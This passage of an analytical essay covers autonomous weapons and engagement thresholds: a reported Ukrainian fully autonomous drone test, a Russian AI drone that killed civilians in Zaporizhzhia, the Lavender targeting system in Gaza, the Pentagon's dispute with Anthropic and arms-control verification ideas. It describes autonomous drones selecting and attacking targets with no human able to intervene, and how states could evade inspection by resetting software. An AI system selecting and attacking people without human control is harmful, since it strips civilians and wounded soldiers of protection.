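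Operators are also scarce and in danger. NV (2025) reports that in July 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone operators, and that AI would eventually let Ukraine take its operators off the battlefield. Fedorov's more immediate aim was to let an operator fly a drone from anywhere in the country. That would protect operators while keeping them in the decision, but it needs a long and reliable link, which jamming can disrupt. According to UNITED24 Media, Kyrylo Budanov, who long ran Ukraine's military intelligence, has said that both sides have pushed their methods of controlling drones close to the limit and that adding more drones no longer shifts the balance. He wants drones that identify targets for themselves.

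These statements are about where the war is going. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is a better guide to what most drones did. It found that software had taken over particular tasks, such as navigation and following a target, but that systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

### The test near Bakhmut

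At least one Ukrainian trial seems to have gone further. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The drones had no link to anyone and used their own software to find and attack targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later checked the area with ordinary drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

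That is an engagement threshold close to zero for anything the software recognised as a soldier or a vehicle. Any caution came from the choice of where to use the weapon, as with the CAPTOR mine. Where civilians have left the front, this may spare most of the people the law protects, but not a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

The evidence is thin. It comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone business and has some interest in showing what Ukrainian drones can do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Because the drones sent back no video, the later flights could show what had been destroyed but not what each drone had aimed at or passed over. Still, Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, which makes it less likely that he made the story up entirely.

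Nothing in the story suggests that a less cautious Russian weapon provoked the test. Jamming explains why a developer would want a mode that works without a link, but these drones flew without one because the experiment was designed that way.

Ukraine apparently did not repeat the test for two years, although the drones had found and killed enemy soldiers and the country was fighting for its survival. This is some of the best evidence that limits can last. The defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage, but that would also rule out the homing software Ukraine uses openly. One academic took the test as a sign that drones work better with people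 in the loop, but the army may equally have stopped because it feared trouble with its allies, or because ten ordinary drones with good pilots were cheaper.

The limit now looks weaker. Other officials at the event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the limit never offered much protection, because an operator under pressure will nearly always defer to the machine. The experiments on automation bias support part of his argument, but a supervisor who stops only a third of the mistakes still saves people whom an unsupervised drone would kill.

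### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. The New York Times investigated the attack with help from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings.

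The operators programmed the drone, a cheap model called Molniya, to fly to that particular station. To stay on course, it could compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the station, its software was meant to choose the final target without help. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, and the examiners said that code on the drone's computer listed the kinds of object it would attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up there.

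Several facts indicate that nobody was flying it. Drones of this type used in the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is popular with robot builders. Its data was not encrypted. Nvidia confirmed the part's identity from photographs but said it did not sell the part in Russia.

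Most of this information comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw two other drones from the attack and photographed the computers inside, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot could intervene. It is much less clear how the software evaluated possible targets, since a list of targets does not show the confidence threshold for an attack.

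The strike is better evidence that Russia gave up the chance to call off an attack than that its software misjudged an ambiguous target. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city. As the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". No one has reported that the drone mistook a person for a tank. It hit a building that a pilot might have avoided, but a skilled pilot would have blown up propane tanks with people close by.

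The Molfar and AIN investigators think Russia would accept such a weapon because it is cheap enough to make mistakes tolerable. Even if a quarter of the weapons went wrong, they argue, the numbers would make up for it. Adding drones does make up for missed targets, but it also makes an attack on the wrong object more likely. Suppose six drones attack, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of going for the wrong object. The chance that at least one hits the right object is 99.98 per cent, but there is also an 82 per cent chance that at least one hits something else. A commander who counts only destroyed targets will therefore be satisfied with a large swarm of error-prone drones, even though the errors harm people on the ground.

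This was probably not the first Russian weapon of its kind. In April, Bondar (2026) judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and had kept deploying it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found nothing an operator could have used to control them, but found a computer capable of running recognition software. The drones kept flying under jamming, picked their own targets and apparently used visual markings to stay together in groups. Bondar later called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, so the earlier casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could trace to the software.

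Bondar attributes the change to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and very heavy losses of equipment, and does not list a Ukrainian weapon with a lower threshold among the causes. Ukraine did contribute, because its jammers made piloted drones less useful, but even a perfectly cautious army would use jamming to defend itself. Two sides could therefore agree never to lower a threshold and still push each other towards autonomy by protecting their own troops.

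Russian law is unlikely to restrain this. A draft law on AI that the government proposed in March 2026 exempts defence and security.

Technical failure has done more to keep drone swarms out of combat. From 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt promoted Grom, a large combat drone that was supposed to lead a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, passing tasks between them in flight. Two years later it announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop the swarm software, and in 2024 it was showing little more than a new airframe. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used the swarm in combat. Russia is quick to send half-finished weapons to the front, so this one probably did not work. The swarm's absence is reassuring for now about Altmann and Sauer's two swarms, but it reflects a lack of ability rather than a decision by Kronshtadt to be careful.

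### Gaza and the demand for targets

The clearest account of people lowering a threshold under pressure is about a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. As Gordon (2026) recounts in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it marked about 37,000 people. The army approved its use about two weeks into the war, after a check of a random sample found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

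One of the officers told +972 that the army lowered the rating needed for a strike on days when too few people scored high enough, because commanders kept demanding more targets. According to another part of the account, officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal requirements. The dispute remains open because no outsider has been able to examine the ratings or the orders. The officers were anonymous, and their account is weaker evidence than documents would be, but it deserves more weight than the denial because six of them described the procedure in detail and the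 denial was general.

If the officer was right, the formula for holding fire does not justify the change, because a shortage of targets does not alter the harm from either kind of error. The shortage only makes the next name on the list more valuable to an officer with a quota to meet.

An average error rate can also obscure how many more people a lower threshold lists by mistake. Suppose 20,000 people have ratings above 90, and 95 per cent of them are militants. An officer lowers the threshold to 80, which adds 10,000 people, of whom 85 per cent are militants. The error rate rises only from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent, but the number of people listed by mistake rises from 1,000 to 2,500.

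People approved the strikes in Gaza and flew the aircraft, so the case does not show what an army would let a machine do alone. It also isn't an example of an arms race, because Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to keep up with. It is relevant to autonomous weapons because the pressure to be less cautious came from within the army. In Gault's *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC warns that such systems produce targets faster and more often, and that people trust them most when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry. A commander who can lower the threshold for a list of names can also lower it in a drone, and no one will have even 20 seconds to object before the drone strikes.

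### The Pentagon's strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, policy has changed more visibly than any weapon has. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI and data, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The main one, the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In this order, Hegseth put the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

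The strategy calls for officials to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets every month and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Because Directive 3000.09 is a department policy and not a statute, the board could in principle waive parts of the review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons.

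Much of the programme has little to do with firing, though. In the speech, Hegseth complained about data stuck in separate databases and gave the services 30 days to list what they held, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If better access to data helped a weapon recognise a civilian aircraft, it could even make the weapon more cautious.

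The strategy also required officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, which led to an open dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon, but its terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it accept all lawful uses. Those could include weapons that Anthropic's terms excluded, because American law does not forbid a weapon that nobody can stop, and Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve one.

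On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its decisions. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive,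 Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle that people are responsible for the use of force.

The dispute was about permission, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon had a weapon ready for Claude to control. A large language model would be a strange choice for a gun that has seconds to fire. If Parnell's statement was sincere, the department gave up a supplier to keep open an option that it did not intend to use. Governments often do this, and it does not prove that anyone has lowered a threshold, but keeping the option open in peacetime makes it easier to use early in a war.

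The episode also shows that a supplier's caution is a weak safeguard when the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic faced a small version of the choice that confronts rival armed forces. If it held back and a competitor did not, it would lose the business, and the military might get a similar product anyway. Competition did not remove the limit entirely, since OpenAI's terms, as Altman described them, kept some of it. But those terms called for human responsibility for the use of force, which is a looser condition than a ban on fully autonomous weapons because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop.

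People have so far kept the final decision to attack in American operations, according to Small Wars Journal. AI helped to find and rank targets in the war with Iran, but a person still decided whether to attack. The journal also cites the programme to build uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, which increases autonomy in sensing and coordination without handing over the decision to use force. Three other developments suggest a move towards less caution. These are the January memo that apparently dropped the rule on human judgment, the June order to revise the directive, and Project Meridian, a new initiative on autonomous weapons that Gault says Elon Musk and the arms maker Palmer Luckey are helping to lead.

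A rival's choice has more to do with the change in this case than in any other, but even here it is mostly a choice that Americans expect a rival to make. The strategy refers to dominance and winning through speed, and it does not depend on evidence that another country has already fielded less cautious weapons.

### China

China, the main rival in American planning, discloses the least about its settings. It has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know who must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass.

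In 2018 China told the UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese paper from 2022 said such a weapon would be unacceptable if it was lethal, acted with no human involvement from start to finish, could not be stopped once its mission had begun, killed indiscriminately, and learned by itself in ways that went beyond what people expected. Hardly any weapon has all five features. A drone with a working stop button would fall outside the definition even if nobody was watching the screen, and so would the Harpy, which does not learn. China could therefore comply with such a ban and still set its weapons to fire at the first sign of an attack.

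In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre thought this was the case where automation would make the least sense for anyone, so both sides probably gave up little by agreeing.

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions, and the army displayed many uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Observers could not tell from the parade how cautiously the weapons were set, because a drone can look the same with a cautious setting or a quick one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who studied dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, reported in 2024 that many of the experts worried about poor data, unreliable systems and whether commanders could trust what AI told them. Horowitz expects these worries to slow any armed force down, but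 a government can overrule its experts, and their articles don't bind the army.

None of this shows whether China has chosen less cautious settings or refused to. That is a problem for an American planner deciding how to set a swarm. The planner cannot tell from what China has published whether it is 40 or 80 per cent likely to be cautious, and in the stag hunt the best setting at 40 per cent is the opposite of the best setting at 80.

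## Could rivals agree on cautious settings and check them?

An American planner could ask China how cautiously it has set its weapons. Two governments that both preferred caution could also agree on a minimum engagement threshold, say 95 per cent, for any weapon near the other's forces. In the stag hunt, this agreement would suit both as long as each believed the other was keeping it, but neither would have a good way to check.

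### Why inspection fails

Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained people can check independently. Their example is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept, let alone a suspicious foreign government.

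Altmann and Sauer note that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be "little more than a checkbox" on a screen. An engagement threshold is even less conspicuous, because it is a single number. Altmann and Sauer expect no state to let others inspect the software that runs its weapons. This is understandable, because a rival who has read the code has a better idea of how to fool it. Even if a state allowed an inspection, it could change the software back within minutes afterwards.

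The main difference from missiles is how quickly a country could undo its compliance. A country that has scrapped its missiles needs months or years to build new ones, and its rivals may notice. But a navy that raised its thresholds for the inspectors could restore the old settings on a thousand drones with one radio message. Checking more drones would not help, because the navy could change the settings after even a perfect inspection.

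Inspecting a weapon's hardware can sometimes rule out human supervision but can't confirm it. The Russian drones used against Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off, but an antenna would not have proved that somebody was watching.

### The glass box

Altmann and Sauer would therefore check a weapon's actions instead of its settings. They propose a treaty that requires human control over selecting and attacking targets. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box", a recorder like an aircraft's black box but with publicly known hardware and software. It would store the sensor and control data passed between the weapon and its operators. If another country suspected that the weapon had attacked without human control, the owner would have to give the encrypted record to an international monitoring organisation.

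The obvious way to cheat is to edit the record before handing it over. In 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a safeguard that uses a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. When an attack was ordered, the box would compute a hash of the data leading up to the order and store it with the time. The state would keep the data secret. If it later had to hand them over, the monitors would recompute the hash and check it against the stored one. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a blockchain, a database designed to resist tampering, might make the scheme more secure.

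A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but the record could have been false from the start. If a program pressed the "approve" button while the operator slept, the box would still record an approval.

The scheme also checks only for a human decision, so it can't show whether the weapon was cautious. For monitors to check an engagement threshold, the box would also have to store the weapon's confidence score for its target. Monitors could then tell if a weapon had fired at a contact scored at 60 per cent when the agreed minimum was 95. But these scores would also reveal how well the weapon's sensors work, so its owner would be reluctant to share them even with a neutral organisation.

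A recorder could help leaders decide, in the hours after two swarms have shot at each other, whether the first shot was deliberate, though it cannot prevent the shooting. The models in Payne's war games could send an opponent a message saying that an escalation had been an accident, but they had no record to prove it. A government with a sealed record could support that claim if it was willing to release the data quickly.

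The glass box would work best on ships, ground launchers and drones that come home. A drone that explodes on its target destroys the recorder too, and it cannot send the hash back first if the enemy is jamming its radio. Many of the drones in Ukraine work this way, including the one that blew up in Zaporizhzhia.

### Keeping the weapons apart

Altmann and Sauer also mention an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between their autonomous weapons, especially swarms. The same agreement could forbid such weapons from attacking certain targets, such as nuclear forces. A list of forbidden targets would be as hard to check as any other software. The distance between rival weapons would be much easier to check, because radar and satellites can often measure it without anyone's permission.

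Suppose two swarms are most dangerous to each other within 10 kilometres, their missiles fly at one kilometre per second, and their drones fly at 50 metres per second. The last column assumes one swarm approaches while the other stays where it is.

| Agreed distance | Missile flight time | Time for a swarm to come within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 10 seconds | None |
| 50 km | 50 seconds | 13 minutes |
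| 200 km | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 63 minutes |

With a 200-kilometre limit, a swarm that broke the agreement would need about an hour to get close. The rival could see it coming and ask why without knowing anything about its software. An owner could still change the setting in minutes, but the change would not be dangerous until the drones had made the journey.

A drone with a remote pilot looks the same as one without, so a distance limit would have to cover both. Small drones are hard to detect from far away, and underwater ones are harder still. In the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait, roughly 130 kilometres wide, a 200-kilometre limit would leave no room for armed drones on both sides. Altmann and Sauer think that a state with autonomous weapons would lose too much military capability to agree to such limits. They are probably right about large zones in disputed waters, where each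 side wants its drones because the other side is there. A smaller distance would reduce that capability less and still give people some minutes to talk.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their warships. The 1972 agreement set rules for how crews should behave when they met, but did not limit the number of ships or weapons. For example, crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. This needed no inspections, because captains could see where the other side's guns were pointing. The two navies also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

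Horowitz's version would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US-Chinese talks about incidents at sea. Rules of behaviour like those of 1972 would be a natural addition. They could require uncrewed ships to announce by radio that nobody is on board, and forbid them to make fast runs at foreign warships or lock targeting radars onto those warships. The other side could detect a breach of any of these rules with its own sensors.

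Such rules would make ambiguous situations rarer. They would also mean that a drone rushing at a foreign ship in peacetime was more likely to be attacking, and that one doing so because of a fault was more likely to be shot at.

The agreement could even give owners a reason to lower their thresholds, because a mistaken shot does less harm if regular contact makes an apology more believable. Cutting *E* from 9 to 4 in the starting case of the formula for holding fire would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. There might then be more mistaken shots, though each would be less likely to start a war.

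The 1972 agreement did not end provocations. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, but nobody fired. The captains knew that a collision was not the start of a war. An autonomous ship would have to hold fire in the same situation, and its rival could not tell beforehand whether it would.

Horowitz's proposal is a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think this approach may be more realistic for now, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. Horowitz sees a start in a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 60 countries have endorsed.

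### Making a promise believable

A government can also try to show restraint without an agreement. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. This problem differs from setting a weapon's threshold, but both require a government to make a believable promise about how it will use software that others can't see.

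A government can make a promise more credible by "tying hands", which means arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks the promise. A public pledge works this way if breaking it would damage the government's reputation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country gains one point by switching from a cautious setting to a quick one, whatever its rival does. Suppose a country has publicly promised caution and would lose three points if others caught it cheating. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would lose 1.5 points on average, more than the one point it gains, so it does better to keep the promise. With a 20 per cent chance, it would lose only 0.6 points on average, so it does better to cheat. The promise is worth keeping only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. A glass box records an attack only after the fact, but it could still help because it would raise that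 chance.

Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in such promises. The first, which they call the *power shift problem*, is that a penalty large enough to deter cheating today may be too small once the country has much more to gain from it. A crisis could have this effect with autonomous weapons. If firing first might save a whole swarm, the gain from a quick setting could rise from one point to ten, and a guaranteed loss of three points would no longer deter cheating.

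The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take over or the same people change their minds. For example, the Pentagon reissued its rule on human judgment in 2023 and apparently dropped it three years later. A rival that had relaxed its own settings because of that rule would have had to reconsider them.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is merely uncertain, since a promise then only has to raise its confidence, not remove all doubt. In the stag hunt, caution makes sense for a country that is at least two-thirds confident that the other side is cautious. A country that is 60 per cent confident needs only a fairly weak signal, such as one that 80 per cent of cautious governments would send but only 60 per cent of others. If it is 40 per cent confident, cautious governments must be three times as likely as others to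 send the signal. Restraint is therefore easier to demonstrate before a crisis lowers the rival's confidence.

The other method is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it very difficult or impossible to break the promise. A navy could patrol a disputed reef with drones too small to carry a missile, or keep its armed drones at a base several hours away. It would give up some military power, but a rival could check much of this from outside, and a new defence minister could not reverse it in minutes. The same is true of spreading out a swarm, which reduces what the navy could lose by waiting.

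### The November 2026 conference

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty is designed so that members can add protocols restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

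Support for a treaty looked strong before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The word "instrument" leaves open whether the result would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a narrower count, taken halfway through the conference, but according to Jurist the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

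The conference began on 16 November with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which most participating states supported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and both it and Russia worked to weaken the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters gave way during the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft contained neither, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

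A group of government experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Løvold considers it a failure that leaves the United States and Russia with a veto over any binding rule. Løvold's reading fits the wording better, since the experts' 2023 mandate was already to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), and the new one, three years later, only moves on to elaborating the instrument itself.

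### Human control in the experts' text

The experts had adopted those elements on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

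The draft discussed in March also recognised that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and it referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). A commander can be part of such a chain without being able to stop the weapon. Critics thought the final version was weaker. The South Korean magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) complained that it had dropped wording on human control and protection. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

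These provisions concern who dies and who is responsible, and none addresses escalation. The definition may also leave out the case that worries Altmann and Sauer most. When two swarms of drones destroy each other, no one has to die, so a weapon that could only shoot down other drones might not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The words about loss of life seem to be a late addition, because the experts' December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred only to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

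A treaty that required a person to approve every attack could still reduce the danger of escalation, even if it did not mention crises, because two swarms could not start a battle within seconds.

The definition depends on what a system can do, not how its owner has set it, so inspectors would have to check its capabilities. A Phalanx gun with an automatic mode might meet the definition even with that mode switched off. Checking capabilities avoids the problem of hidden settings, but the definition also covers many weapons that navies already rely on. In the EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari points out that networks add another difficulty. One sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

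### The case against a ban

Jurist reports that Russia argues the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty answer that governments did not write those laws with automated targeting in mind. Whichever side is right about protecting civilians, Russia's argument is weak on escalation, because a shot that those laws allow can still start a war.

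Other opponents of a ban say it would give up real benefits. Altmann and Sauer summarise this case fairly, although they reject it. Autonomous weapons could perform better with fewer people. They need no radio link, which an enemy could jam or hijack, and without the delay of a link they would beat slower, remotely controlled rivals. Supporters also expect them to wait longer than soldiers before firing, so a ban would outlaw weapons that could risk being hit first.

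That is a serious objection, but the benefit depends on a setting the rival cannot see, so it may still prepare for a drone that is quick to fire. The argument is stronger when the aim is to protect civilians, because they benefit from a cautious setting whether or not the enemy knows about it.

The opponents' most practical argument is that a ban would restrain only the countries that kept it. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a permanent ban, reject a temporary moratorium partly because the technology has so many civilian uses that a country could easily spoil the agreement. A permanent ban would have the same weakness, but they reply that it might offer enough benefits for governments to put serious effort into verification.

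They also cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which banned a military practice but not the underlying technology. It shows that states can ban a weapon before it is in wide use. Cheating would be harder to detect with autonomous weapons, though, because a blinding laser injures its victims in a recognisable way, while a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target.

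Løvold expects countries that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. They could then agree on much stricter terms, but the rivals whose settings matter most might never join. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about this way in 1997, without Russia or the United States. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia.
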